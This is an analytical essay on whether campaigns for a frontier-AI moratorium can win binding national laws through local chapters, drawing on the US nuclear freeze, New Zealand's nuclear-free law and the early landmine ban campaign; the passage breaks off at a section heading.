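# Whether transnational movements can win national AI legislation through local chapters

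## What counts as a win, and how campaigns are organised

Several campaign groups want governments to agree on an international halt to the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. A moratorium is a legally required halt of this kind, lasting for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Other campaigners ask only for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) that by September 2026 there were bills to ban it in both the United States and the United Kingdom. Whatever diplomats negotiate, AI companies and their data centres are subject to the laws of the countries they are in, so in practice a campaign for an international halt mostly has to win votes in national legislatures.

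A group with this aim and money for ten salaries could hire organisers to recruit volunteers and set up chapters, or lobbyists to brief legislators and their aides. Chapters are local or national units with their own members and some freedom of action. Existing AI groups have chosen differently. PauseAI is a federation of national chapters, while ControlAI runs *Superintelligent AI*, a campaign to prohibit the development of superintelligence whose staff brief lawmakers themselves.

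There are good arguments for hiring organisers and for hiring lobbyists, and *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, a research review by Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), contains evidence for both. The case for organisers draws on the political scientist Theda Skocpol, who argued that a mass organisation in the United States needs members spread widely enough to cover a Congress elected district by district. She argued that newer advocacy groups, with a Washington office and a membership on paper, often lack that spread. The case for lobbyists draws on the Townsend Plan, an American movement for old-age pensions that gained almost a million members very quickly in 1934 but then could not present coherent testimony in Congress. Its Washington lobbyists were short of staff and often at odds with the leaders who recruited supporters. Townsend leaders had also attracted members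 by calling for pensions of $200 a month, and opponents used that figure to turn the public against the movement's own bill, which offered less.

Hiring organisers does not by itself produce working chapters, either. Karpf, who writes on political organising, argues that volunteers who have no say in running an organisation will not stay committed to it, but that sharing power with them creates its own problems. A group that wants the benefit of chapters has to give up some control.

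### Four questions to ask of any campaign

In a federated structure, chapters run their own work under a shared name, demand and rules. In a centralized structure, a single staff sets the demand, controls the money and deals with lawmakers. In a coalition, independent organisations share a demand but keep their own names, money and leaders.

| | Federated structure | Centralized structure | Coalition |
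|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the demand? | A central body or a vote of the chapters; every chapter then carries the same demand | The central staff | The member organisations, by negotiation; each may ask for more on its own account |
| Who controls the name and the money? | The centre owns the name and lends it out under rules; chapters often raise some money themselves | The central staff | Each member keeps its own |
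| Who meets the legislators? | Mostly chapter members, often as constituents | The central staff | Each member's own people, sometimes in a joint delegation |
| Who can leave, and who can expel whom? | A chapter can leave but loses the name; the centre can take the name away | Supporters can stop giving or signing, and have no unit to take with them | A member can walk out with its name, money and supporters intact |

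The questions owe much to *Internal Affairs* (2012), in which the political scientist Wendy Wong asked why some human rights organisations run more successful international campaigns than others. As Quarter (2014) explains in *Book Review*, Wong divided control over an organisation's agenda into three powers: proposing what to campaign for, enforcing that choice, and carrying it out. Enforcement means a veto, or the power to stop a deviating member from using the organisation's trademark. In Wong's account, the most successful groups centralised proposal and enforcement but let local units carry out the campaigns. Local people know what will work in their own country, and they work harder when they make some of the decisions.

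The evidence for this is thin. Wong studied seven organisations, and Quarter could not tell why Wong chose those seven and thought a more rigorous test would need a broader sample. Wong was also explaining influence over "the policies, viewpoints and behavior of states", in Wong's words in openDemocracy's *A time for change?*, which is a looser standard than getting a statute passed. Still, if Wong is even roughly right, the choice between ten organisers and ten lobbyists is partly a false one, because an organisation can keep strict control of its demands while giving its members latitude in how they make them.

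Most real campaigns are mixtures of this sort. Amnesty International has members in many countries, but for its first 49 years it kept nearly all its research within its International Secretariat, and Wong credits that arrangement for the consistency of its work against torture. The campaign to ban landmines was a coalition open to all, but according to Wong, the leading organisations set its agenda. *Governance for global integration* (Ebrahim, Brown and Batliwala, 2022) examines ten international advocacy organisations and uses four categories to describe how they governed themselves (federation, confederation, network and "constituency backbone"). It also describes headquarters trying to unite country units over which they had limited authority.

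The presence of ordinary members in a campaign does not show who is in charge. In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an online action, the American environmental group Food & Water Watch offers supporters a prewritten letter to Congress, to which they add their name and address. A senator's office then hears from constituents who had no say in the demand. According to *Lone wolves, mobilizers and organizers* (2023), advocacy organisations differ significantly in how much they empower their members, and few scholars of international relations have studied this difference. Chapters are at least common. In *Persistence and change among nationally federated social movements*, McCarthy (2005) estimated that about a quarter of local movement organisations in the United States were affiliates of national ones.

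Labels are therefore a poor guide to how a group is organised. A group can call itself a grassroots network while three people in an office decide its demands. It is safer to answer the four questions separately, because the answers may fall in different columns of the table.

### From a resolution to an enforced law

Campaigners use the word "win" for very different things. Ranked by legal force, the results they report form a ladder:

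1. A resolution, in which a legislature or one of its chambers states an opinion.
2. An introduced bill, meaning a draft law that one or more legislators have put before their colleagues.
3. A statute, or a budget clause with legal force, that the national legislature has passed.
4. A ratified treaty together with its implementing legislation, the national statute that makes the treaty's duties enforceable at home.
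5. A law that later governments keep on the books and that officials and courts enforce.

Only statutes, implemented treaties and enforced laws are binding. Resolutions and introduced bills oblige nobody to do anything. If a parliament resolved by a huge majority that companies ought to stop training larger models, a company could start a training run the next morning and no court would have grounds to stop it. (Names can confuse matters. A joint resolution of the US Congress becomes law once both chambers pass it and the president signs it, and it then belongs with the statutes.)

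The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows how far an introduced bill is from a law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it, and Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a petition in its support, lists it as H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate. The bill has no legal force and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

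The lower rungs still matter to a campaign. Amenta and colleagues divide lawmaking into four stages (setting the agenda, writing the content, passing the bill and implementing it) and report that issues that reach the agenda have a better chance of producing gains later. Protest has its greatest influence at the agenda-setting stage. That influence does not automatically carry over to later stages, and some of what helps a movement recruit hinders it once legislators are negotiating a bill's wording. Legislators can also grant symbolic benefits mainly to reassure voters, and a resolution is an easy way to do so.

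A campaign's success depends on both how binding the result is and how close the text comes to the demand. A statute can bind everyone and still give the campaign a tenth of what it asked for. Conversely, Amenta and colleagues note that a movement with far-reaching goals may fail to get its programme and still win substantial new advantages for the people it represents. The law also has to be national. State and city laws bind the people they cover, but a developer can often avoid them by moving the work outside their jurisdiction.

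Enforcement ranks highest because a legislature can repeal a law it has passed and a ministry can neglect it. These risks matter more for a moratorium than for most laws. A pension law that lasts ten years has still paid ten years of pensions, but a halt to AI development that the next government drops may have achieved only a delay, unless somebody used the time.

### How a treaty becomes national law

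Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding. The state then owes duties to the other parties, but whether anyone inside the country has duties is a separate question. *The implementation of international law in the national legal order*, a Leiden University study, notes that international law relies heavily on states to carry it out and leaves them wide freedom over how to do so, though sometimes the national legislature has to act.

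Lawyers broadly divide countries into monist states, where ratifying a treaty makes it national law that courts can apply directly, and dualist states, where the legislature must first pass a separate statute. Peace and Justice Initiative's *How does international law apply in a domestic legal system?* illustrates the difference with the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. The division roughly follows legal families. Many civil-law countries need no specific statute, while common-law countries do, according to testimony to the Canadian House of Commons foreign affairs committee published by openparliament.ca.

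Some monist states give direct effect only to treaties that are "self-executing". According to the Peace and Justice Initiative's *Self-executing treaties*, such a treaty must aim specifically at individuals, creating rights or duties that they can enforce in national courts, and its rules must be precise enough to need no further national measures. A moratorium treaty would probably struggle to meet either condition. Its main duty would fall on governments, which would have to stop developers from training systems beyond some limit, and each country would have to decide who inspects data centres, with what powers, and what the penalties are. Campaigners will therefore probably need a statute in most monist countries too.

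In the United Kingdom, a dualist state, ratifying a treaty and legislating for it are separate steps. The official notes to the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* (2010) explain that the House of Commons can make ratification unlawful by resolving against it. The government can respond with a statement of its reasons, which starts a new period of 21 sitting days, as UK Parliament's *Treaty* describes. In a Lords debate in March 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, one speaker called this power "more theoretical than real" because governments tend to refuse time for the debate it depends on. The 2010 Act did not alter the older rule that a treaty changes domestic law only if Parliament passes an Act to give it effect. A campaign will have more leverage over British legislators through the implementing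 Act than through the vote on ratification.

A comparison by the Parliament of Australia found that some countries rank ratified treaties above ordinary statutes, while others let later legislation override them. In countries that allow this, a moratorium treaty would last at home for about as long as a majority supports it.

### Did the campaign cause the law?

Say a campaign runs for three years and a statute passes in the fourth. The campaign will claim credit. Under the standard that Amenta and colleagues set, someone has to show that the statute would not have passed without the movement or particular things it did. This is hard for two main reasons.

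The record of movement success is skewed because people remember campaigns that won and researchers study the large ones. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles published in leading sociology journals between 2001 and 2009, covering 54 movements or movement organisations. In all but four cases, the researchers had found some positive link between the movement and a political outcome. But 31 of the 54 belonged to five of the six movement families that the *New York Times* covered most in the twentieth century. Only 3 of the 24 analyses of the biggest three (labour, Black civil rights and feminism) found weak influence or none, while 13 of the 30 analyses of other movements found weak, no or negative influence. The true rate of failure is presumably higher, since even the smaller movements in the review were prominent enough for somebody to publish an article about them. Expectations may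 also play a part, as *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* observes that scholars usually start out assuming that movements matter.

Governments also often act for reasons of their own. Amenta and colleagues cite affirmative action in the United States, where Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians benefited from Labor Department rules although the organisations representing them had done little to obtain them. White ethnic groups lobbied for the same benefits and failed because of how policymakers perceived them. Anyone who looked only at which groups benefited would have credited the wrong organisations. Even when movements did matter, the size of their effect depended on something else in 47 of the 50 positive findings, most often on which party held power.

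Even when a campaign causes a law to pass, having or lacking chapters may have made no difference. Amenta and colleagues conclude that no organisational form helps in every political context. They also list kinds of policy that movements have found very hard to change under any form: those close to a country's main political divisions, those with a great deal of money or power at stake, military matters, and questions on which public opinion is very strong. Frontier AI arguably fits at least two of these categories. Comparing a centralised campaign that fails on AI with a federated one that succeeded on an easier subject is therefore a poor way to judge which structure works better.

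Amenta and colleagues suggest that historians look for evidence that a campaign changed political leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes of legislators whose support the bill needed, or the speed or manner of its implementation. Each of these changes leaves traces. For example, a clause in a minister's draft changes after a meeting, or a member who had announced a vote against the bill votes for it and explains why. A list of the legislators a campaign has met is evidence of access, but it doesn't establish that any of these four changes occurred.

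## The US nuclear freeze and New Zealand's nuclear-free law

In the early 1980s, peace campaigners in the United States and New Zealand used much the same tactic. They had little access to the officials who made nuclear policy, so they asked town meetings, local voters and city councils to take positions. Both campaigns won wide local support. The American campaign then got a nonbinding resolution through one chamber of Congress. New Zealand's parliament passed a statute in June 1987 that still keeps nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships out of the country's ports.

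### Ballots for a freeze

In 1979 American peace groups wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons by itself, the historian Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. That December Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, urged a gathering of these groups to demand that the Soviet Union stop too, which she thought most Americans would support. She drafted a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. After taking comments from other peace leaders, she published it in April 1980 with three established peace organisations. She also helped write a strategy for the years to 1984, in which the campaign would win over peace groups, then large interest groups, then middle America, and only then enter electoral politics.

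Local organisers did not wait for this. Randy Kehler, who worked at a community peace centre in western Massachusetts, had heard of a similar proposal that Senator Mark Hatfield made during the Senate's debate on the SALT II arms treaty. In the WGBH interview *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, Kehler describes collecting signatures from January 1980 to put the idea on the ballot in about 62 towns. (The organisers first called it a moratorium but switched to "freeze" because they thought it a better word. The word returned in 2026 with the "Freeze AI" walkout.) According to Wittner, the movement's leaders were dismayed because they did not want to risk losing their first test. In November, 59 of the 62 towns voted in favour.

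In the presidential election on the same day, the area narrowly voted for Ronald Reagan, who was promising a military build-up. Kehler thought that Reagan and the freeze had each won by about two to one in the town of Colrain. He took this as proof that Reagan had no mandate for an arms race. It also meant that people could vote for the freeze and still vote for a candidate who would fight it.

The freeze then spread quickly. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed it. That autumn, freeze questions were on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the American electorate. Nine of the ten states (all but Arizona) and all but three of the localities voted yes. The freeze won 61.5 per cent of the vote in Oregon (Matassa, 1982, *Oregon awaits the freeze*) and 66 per cent in New Jersey (Ballotpedia, *New Jersey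 Public Question No. 1 (1982)*). Wittner calls it the largest referendum on a single issue in American history, though the political scientist Austin Ranney (1983) found that the freeze did not bring out unusual numbers of voters. Average turnout was 37.6 per cent on the freeze questions, against 40.2 per cent for all referendums.

These measures had very little legal content. Oregon's required the governor to write to President Reagan. California's authorised its governor to do the same, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), a paper by opponents of the freeze. After the vote, campaign leaders assembled a delegation that included at least one Catholic bishop and several scientists, and asked to meet the president. Kehler recalled that the White House eventually thanked them for their support in a one-paragraph form letter and said the president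 was busy.

### A clearinghouse and a lobby

The campaign held its founding conference in March 1981, hired Kehler as its first employee and put its national office in St Louis, far from the East Coast peace groups that had offered to house it. Its budget for the first year was about $40,000. The office called itself a clearinghouse and had little control over the groups that used the campaign's name. By early 1982 new groups were forming fast. "Not only were we not creating them," Kehler said, "we couldn't even keep track of them." Each list of groups was out of date before it was printed.

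The freeze was therefore looser than a strictly federated structure. It had a single demand, taken from Forsberg's text, and an annual national conference. But anyone could start a freeze group, and the movement's office couldn't list its groups, so it could hardly have disciplined them. This worked extremely well for a while. By mid-1982, according to Wittner, the movement was established in three-quarters of the country's congressional districts. The Heritage Foundation credited the ballot victories partly to "extremely efficient organizing by state and local freeze activists" and partly to a shortage of local groups on the other side. Kehler likewise said that the opposition was based in Washington and had nobody in the small towns.

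The freeze campaign also worked in Washington. A letter to members of the House, held in the Reagan Library, gives one address for the St Louis clearinghouse and another for the campaign's Washington representative, Reuben McCornack. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Freeze Movement*, the Freeze Campaign concentrated on local mobilisation, while the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), an older peace organisation, tended to focus more on policy. The most detailed description of the lobbying comes from an opponent. *Freeze campaign is flim flam not grassroots*, on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, draws on papers from a coordinating body called the Monday Group. The papers listed each congressman with code letters for the lobbying groups assigned to him, and set dates for recruiting co-sponsors, organising phone trees and holding a two-day national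 call-in. These look like the methods any competent campaign with supporters in most districts would use, though Schlafly's site presents them as proof that the movement was a sham.

Kehler and Forsberg had not planned to take the freeze to Congress so early, because they expected to lose there unless they first built support across the country. Then the Vermont votes made the national news, and Senator Edward Kennedy called to say he and Hatfield wanted to introduce a freeze resolution. Kehler and Forsberg were torn, but "who was going to say no to Senators Kennedy and Hatfield"? The two senators introduced the resolution in March 1982. In August, before the campaign had a real lobbying network, the House voted 204 to 202 to replace the freeze text with a substitute the administration preferred.

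### Why the 1983 resolution bound nobody

The House tried again in 1983. After 42 hours of debate over six days, it passed House Joint Resolution 13 on 4 May by 278 votes to 149.

The freeze resolution was a joint resolution, which can become law, but its wording made it symbolic. As Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* summarises the text, it set out what American negotiators should seek in arms talks with the Soviet Union, including "an immediate, mutual, and verifiable freeze". Until the two countries had ratified an agreement, the United States could still modernise and deploy nuclear weapons to maintain its deterrent. The resolution also left the president's treaty-making powers unchanged. Even if the Senate had approved it and Reagan had signed it, it would not by itself have stopped any American weapons programme.

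Members of the House were confused about whether the freeze resolution was binding. *The nuclear freeze resolution* (MacKay, 1983) describes Republicans mocking the chairman of the foreign affairs committee for treating the text as binding at one moment and non-binding at another. Republicans also won an amendment under which the freeze would lapse if arms reductions did not follow within a reasonable, specified time. Their leader, Bob Michel, said that "the pure 'freeze' has lost", but Kehler thought the amendments had left the freeze basically intact.

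The Senate never passed the freeze. In March 1983, 34 of the 100 senators supported it, according to the newspaper report *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*, and Reagan was ready to use his veto. When Kennedy tried to attach a freeze to another measure on 31 October, the Senate voted 58 to 40 to table (set aside) the amendment (Voteview, *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*).

Kehler later saw the House vote as partly an illusion. A few weeks after passing the resolution, the same House approved the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile, and angry freeze supporters began to talk about "freeze phonies". Kehler guessed that of the roughly 250 members who voted for the freeze, fewer than a hundred, perhaps only 50, thought it a good idea. He thought the rest were under pressure from constituents and believed the freeze would never happen, which made it "a free, throwaway vote". His estimate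 is only a guess, but it fits the votes on the MX, which the local groups lacked the power to block even though they had won the resolution.

### After 1984

The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform. Their candidate, Walter Mondale, supported it when he met disarmament leaders but, as Kehler put it, "minced words" in front of general audiences. He lost to Reagan. The campaign's national conference that December was its largest yet, but press coverage had dropped after 1983 and organisers felt they were losing influence. In 1987 the Freeze Campaign merged with SANE, and the combined organisation is now called Peace Action.

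Kehler argued that the movement declined because it had confused a citizens' campaign with a congressional lobby. A lobby has to work with what Congress will currently accept, but Kehler thought citizens should hold out for the whole demand. Once the campaign began breaking the freeze into "bite-sized pieces", nobody was left to insist on the freeze itself. Kehler also admitted underestimating Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile shield, which offered frightened voters another way out of the arms race.

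The political scientist David Meyer puts more weight on American institutions than on the movement's choices. His *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993) argues that the US system fragments and co-opts challengers by giving them fairly easy access and many places to take part. Much of the freeze's history fits this argument. The movement had two famous senators as sponsors within two years of publishing its Call, and it could spend its energy on a great many city councils, legislatures and committees. Meyer's later paper, *How to Save the World*, argues that mobilisation falls when governments appear able to manage a problem again, even if they haven't solved it. By that account, Reagan's return to arms talks took away the reason to march, and a purer citizens' campaign would probably have shrunk too.

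Scholars also disagree about what the freeze achieved. Wittner argues that it succeeded. Reagan's communications director recalled that many colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their defence plans, and officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and the State Department formed a group to counter it. In April 1982 Reagan began saying publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Wittner also credits Western peace activists with influencing the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. A Macmillan book concludes instead that the movement was vigorous at the grass roots but failed to stop the testing, production or deployment of nuclear weapons. Meyer takes a middle view, counting Reagan's change of language as a small but real effect that led to more concrete gains later. He notes that activists nearly always ask for much more than they get.

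Several of the more favourable accounts come from people close to the movement. David Cortright, a former executive director of SANE, wrote *Peace Works*, about the citizen's role in ending the Cold War, and Publishers Weekly called its argument "boosterish". Wittner's claim that the superpowers had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s is also overstated, since a 1992 American law allowed up to 15 more tests. After the 1983 resolution, however, Congress did pass binding limits on two kinds of weapons test.

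### The test limits Congress did enact

In the early 1980s the US Air Force was developing a small missile, launched from an F-15 fighter, to destroy satellites. In 1983 the Federation of American Scientists called for a mutual moratorium on testing such weapons against objects in space. A year later the House voted for a ban, but the Senate preferred something weaker. Their compromise banned tests until March 1985 and then allowed up to three, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985).

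The president also had to certify before any test that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate limits on anti-satellite weapons. Reagan did so in August 1985. Opponents went to court, arguing that the certification fell short of what Congress had required. The judge found that the issue was mainly a "political question" and that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, Physics Today reported. The next day, an F-15 destroyed a satellite that was still sending back scientific data. The condition was legally binding but did not prevent the test. An aide to George Brown, the California congressman who led the fight for a ban, concluded that only an absolute restriction would be enough.

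Brown's side got something close to that in December 1985, when Congress put a ban on anti-satellite (ASAT) tests against objects in space into a catch-all spending bill. The ban would end if the Soviet Union resumed its own tests, so Peace Magazine (1986) described it as "in effect, an ASAT freeze." The ban needed regular renewal, and the House voted to extend it in 1987. In 1988 the House voted 205 to 197 against making it indefinite, but by then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space*, earlier action by Congress had already led the administration to give up its plans for such tests.

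The freeze's local groups can claim only a little credit for the restrictions. Physics Today said that "science lobbyists and members of Congress" worked hardest for them, which describes a small expert campaign. The town-meeting votes had not been about satellites, and the 1987 House vote was largely along party lines. The freeze may well have helped make arms control a cause that Democrats wanted to be seen fighting for. It had also familiarized millions of people with the formula of stopping for as long as the other side stops. Neither is evidence that a freeze group changed a particular vote.

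The freeze has a better claim to credit for the 1992 nuclear test moratorium, because ending nuclear tests was one of its three original demands. The House voted repeatedly in the 1980s to restrict them. In 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests* reported a vote of 234 to 187 to ban all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union did the same and allowed American scientists to install monitoring equipment. The administration refused, saying it needed tests to modernise its weapons.

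In 1992 Congress finally won a halt to nuclear testing. The House passed a one-year moratorium by 237 votes to 167. In the Senate, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Hatfield and the Democratic leader George Mitchell recruited James Exon, a hawkish Democrat from Nebraska, and rewrote the bill. Their version stopped tests for only nine months, but it also called for ending all testing after 1996 and negotiating a worldwide ban. It passed by 68 to 26. According to the League of Conservation Voters (1992), the bill allowed up to 15 tests for safety and reliability after the nine months, then none after 30 September 1996 unless the former Soviet states tested. The senators had attached these terms to an energy and water funding bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed "very reluctantly", in the words of Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019).

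Sources differ on why Congress cut off money for nuclear tests in 1992 and not in 1987. Peace Policy, a University of Notre Dame publication, says that a campaign started by the group American Peace Test convinced Congress to do so. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also credits disarmament and religious groups with mobilising constituents across the country before the House vote. Arms Control Today instead emphasises Moscow's role. Gorbachev announced a year-long halt to Soviet tests in October 1991, Boris Yeltsin confirmed it for Russia and called on the United States to reciprocate, and members of Congress responded with a bill. *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021) also cites a French moratorium and two decades of complaints from other countries that the nuclear powers had not delivered a test ban.

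The diplomatic explanation accounts better for the timing. The House had been willing for years, and the change came mostly in the Senate, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia had stopped testing. Public pressure in the districts kept the House majority in place but cannot by itself explain 68 votes in the Senate. Wittner would reply that the movement also influenced Gorbachev, and that he halted Soviet tests in the 1980s on the advice of Western campaigners. If that is right, the freeze affected American law through the Soviet government, a route that campaigners in Vermont had not expected.

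Hatfield is the clearest link between the movement and the binding law. He proposed a halt in 1979, co-sponsored the freeze in 1982 and led the Senate fight in 1992. Kehler believed Hatfield had taken the idea largely from advisers, including members of Sojourners, a Christian community in Washington, who had been in discussions with Forsberg and other peace activists. The link therefore ran through a few people who knew Hatfield and attended prayer breakfasts with him.

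### New Zealand, council by council

New Zealand was allied with the United States and Australia under the 1951 ANZUS treaty, and it allowed visits by American warships that might be carrying nuclear weapons. In 1980 two campaigners, George Armstrong and Andrew Beyer, proposed to make the country nuclear-free one place at a time. According to the Disarmament and Security Centre's *Nuclear Free Zones Campaign*, people declared their homes, workplaces, churches and marae (Māori meeting grounds) nuclear-free, put up a sticker and registered with the organisers. Then they pressed their local councils to declare their areas nuclear-free too. In March 1981 Devonport, home of the country's navy, became the first elected council to declare itself a nuclear-free zone. In 1982 Christchurch became the first city to do so.

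Larry Ross, a Canadian immigrant, ran the New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone Committee from his home in Christchurch and supported the campaign with posters and stickers. As in the American freeze, local groups were numerous and largely independent. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Taking a nuclear free policy to the world* refers to more than 300 peace groups from the early 1980s onwards, and the Disarmament and Security Centre's *History of NZ Legislation* counts 350 active local groups by 1986. An account from the Pacific Media Centre calls the nuclear-free zones "a clever strategy" because they gave activists a manageable goal and forced elected councils to take a stand.

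By 1984 there were 86 local zones, covering 61 per cent of the population. When Dunedin joined at the third attempt in late 1986, the total reached 104 zones and 72 per cent, according to the newspaper report *Increase in nuclear weapon-free zones*. These percentages count everyone who lived in a zone, whatever their views, so a single vote by Dunedin's council added 6 points. Opinion polls are a better guide to what people thought. The Global Nonviolent Action Database reports that opposition to nuclear-armed warships rose from 32 per cent in 1978 to 72 per cent in 1983.

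The councils had no power over foreign warships, but the Labour Party, then in opposition, would have that power if it won a general election. Hannah reported in *Labour pledges N-free zone, A.N.Z.U.S. renegotiation* that the party's leader, David Lange, promised in June 1984 to declare the country and its waters out to 12 miles nuclear-free by law. That same month parliament was considering an opposition bill with the same aim, and Marilyn Waring, a member of the governing National Party, supported it. The prime minister, Robert Muldoon, attacked her savagely, and she withdrew her support from the party's caucus. According to NZHistory, her decision was largely why Muldoon called an early election for 14 July. Labour won it with a strong majority. Helen Clark, then a young Labour MP and later prime minister, recalled of the nuclear-free promise that "people expected that it would be implemented".

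The pledge took three years to become law. The New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987 makes the country's land, inland waters, territorial sea and airspace a nuclear-free zone. Within the zone, New Zealand citizens and residents may not make, acquire, possess or control a nuclear explosive device, and nobody may station or test one. Nuclear-powered ships may not enter the country's internal waters, including its harbours, but ships keep their ordinary right of passage through the territorial sea. The prime minister may approve a visit by a foreign warship only if satisfied that it will not be carrying nuclear weapons. Breaking the main prohibitions is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

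The provision on warships forced a choice on the United States, whose policy was neither to confirm nor to deny that a given ship carried nuclear weapons. According to *April 1982*, from the national museum Te Papa, Washington responded to New Zealand's stance by downgrading the country from "ally" to "friend". Governments of both main parties have since kept the Act, which puts it on the highest rung of the ladder, among laws that outlast the government that passed them.

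The councils' contribution to this is less certain than campaign histories suggest. The Disarmament and Security Centre, itself part of the peace movement, says the zones created significant political pressure at the national level. Brian Sinclair, in a University of Waikato thesis on the dispute with the United States, argues that after the 1960s peace campaigners drew their motivation chiefly from the ideas of the New Left, and that by 1984 the same ideas had strongly influenced the Labour Party too. If Sinclair is right, Labour may not have needed much persuading. An earlier Labour government had sent a navy frigate to protest against French nuclear tests in 1973, long before people began putting nuclear-free stickers on their letterboxes.

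Both explanations can be partly true. Shared beliefs would explain why Labour wanted the policy, and the zones may help explain why it thought the policy was safe to campaign on. Three of the four main parties campaigned on anti-nuclear policies in 1984, and Sinclair's point about Labour does not explain why the other two did. The election result is therefore a poor measure of how much the issue mattered, because voters unhappy with Muldoon for other reasons, such as the economy, would mostly have voted for an anti-nuclear party anyway.

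### Why New Zealand got a statute

Organisation does not explain the difference. Both movements were made up of self-governing local groups, with a small office that supplied materials but had little or no authority over them, and both took their demand to elected local bodies. If anything, the Americans were better equipped, with professional lobbyists in Washington as well as volunteers in most districts.

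The difference between the party systems explains more. New Zealand's parliament has a single chamber, and a party with a majority there forms the government and can normally pass what it promised. The peace movement therefore needed one large party to adopt its policy and win an election. The US freeze movement persuaded the Democrats to adopt its policy in 1984, but they lost the presidential election. Even if they had won, a freeze law would have needed majorities in both the House and the Senate, where members fairly often vote against their party's platform. Muldoon's majority was also so thin that a single rebel mattered a great deal, while no member of Congress had comparable leverage over Reagan.

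Local votes also influenced the choice of a government in New Zealand, but mostly did not in the United States. Americans could vote for both the freeze and Reagan on the same ballot, as many did in Colrain, so neither Reagan nor a local congressman had to fear that a vote for the freeze would mean a vote against them. New Zealanders never had a separate national ballot on nuclear ships, so those who wanted the ships banned had to choose a party that would do it at the general election. Two cases are too few to make a rule about referendums.

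New Zealand's small size probably also helped, since 86 councils were enough to cover 61 per cent of the population. In the United States, according to Wittner, more than 370 city councils, 71 county councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had endorsed the freeze by November 1983, but the campaign was still well short of a majority in the Senate.

The New Zealand demand was also far easier to grant. The country had no nuclear weapons to give up, and its parliament could close the ports without anyone else's agreement, though doing so cooled relations with Washington. The freeze would have required the United States to stop building weapons central to its defence policy, and it depended on an agreement with the Soviet Union that Congress could not negotiate. The limits that Congress did enact between 1985 and 1992 were much narrower. They covered only testing, and in both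 cases Moscow had already stopped its own tests.

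## The landmine ban and the nuclear weapons ban treaty

The American freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to halt their nuclear buildup together, but Congress could not commit the Soviet Union. In the 1990s a coalition against landmines instead pressed individual countries to give up the weapon on their own, then helped the willing governments write a treaty without waiting for the rest. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 had 166 member states at its height in 2025, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) copied the method and in 2017 won a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has them has joined.

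### Six organisations and a coordinator

An antipersonnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or civilian, steps on it or comes close, and it can stay live for decades after a war ends. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) began in October 1992 with six founding organisations, according to its *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). They were Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. They already worked in mined countries across four regions, and the mines were hindering their work. The veterans' foundation had hired an organiser, Jody Williams, who became the campaign's coordinator.

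*International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, a profile on the Nobel Prize website, notes that the campaign called itself a "flexible network" from the start. In 1993 the six founders became a formal steering committee. Dozens of national campaigns formed and hundreds of organisations joined, and the committee added members in 1996 and 1997. For most of the years before the treaty, the campaign's central organisation was little more than this committee and Williams.

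Judged by the four questions about structure, the early ICBL was a coalition. Its founders first agreed to demand an international ban on the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, along with more money for clearing mines and helping victims. Organisations that joined later accepted these demands as written. A group that preferred a ban with exceptions could stay out, but it had little chance of reopening the question. This fits Wong's finding that a few leading organisations set the agenda of a campaign open to all.

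Each member kept its own name, donors and bank account. The national campaigns were usually coalitions themselves, although they looked like chapters and many had matching names. Human Rights Watch chaired the US Campaign to Ban Landmines, as it mentions in *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). National campaigners met their own ministers and legislators and chose their own tactics. Any of them could have left with everything they had brought, and the steering committee could only have asked them to stay.

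The campaign built a more substantial central organisation only after it won its treaty. In 1998 it set up Landmine Monitor, a research network that reports every year on what each government has done. In 2011 it merged with the coalition against cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives). The two now share a board, which oversees strategy, finance and staff, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Governance Board*. Governments fund much of the Monitor. Its 2025 funders included Norway, Canada, Germany and the United States, which has never joined the landmine treaty.

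### The first national bans

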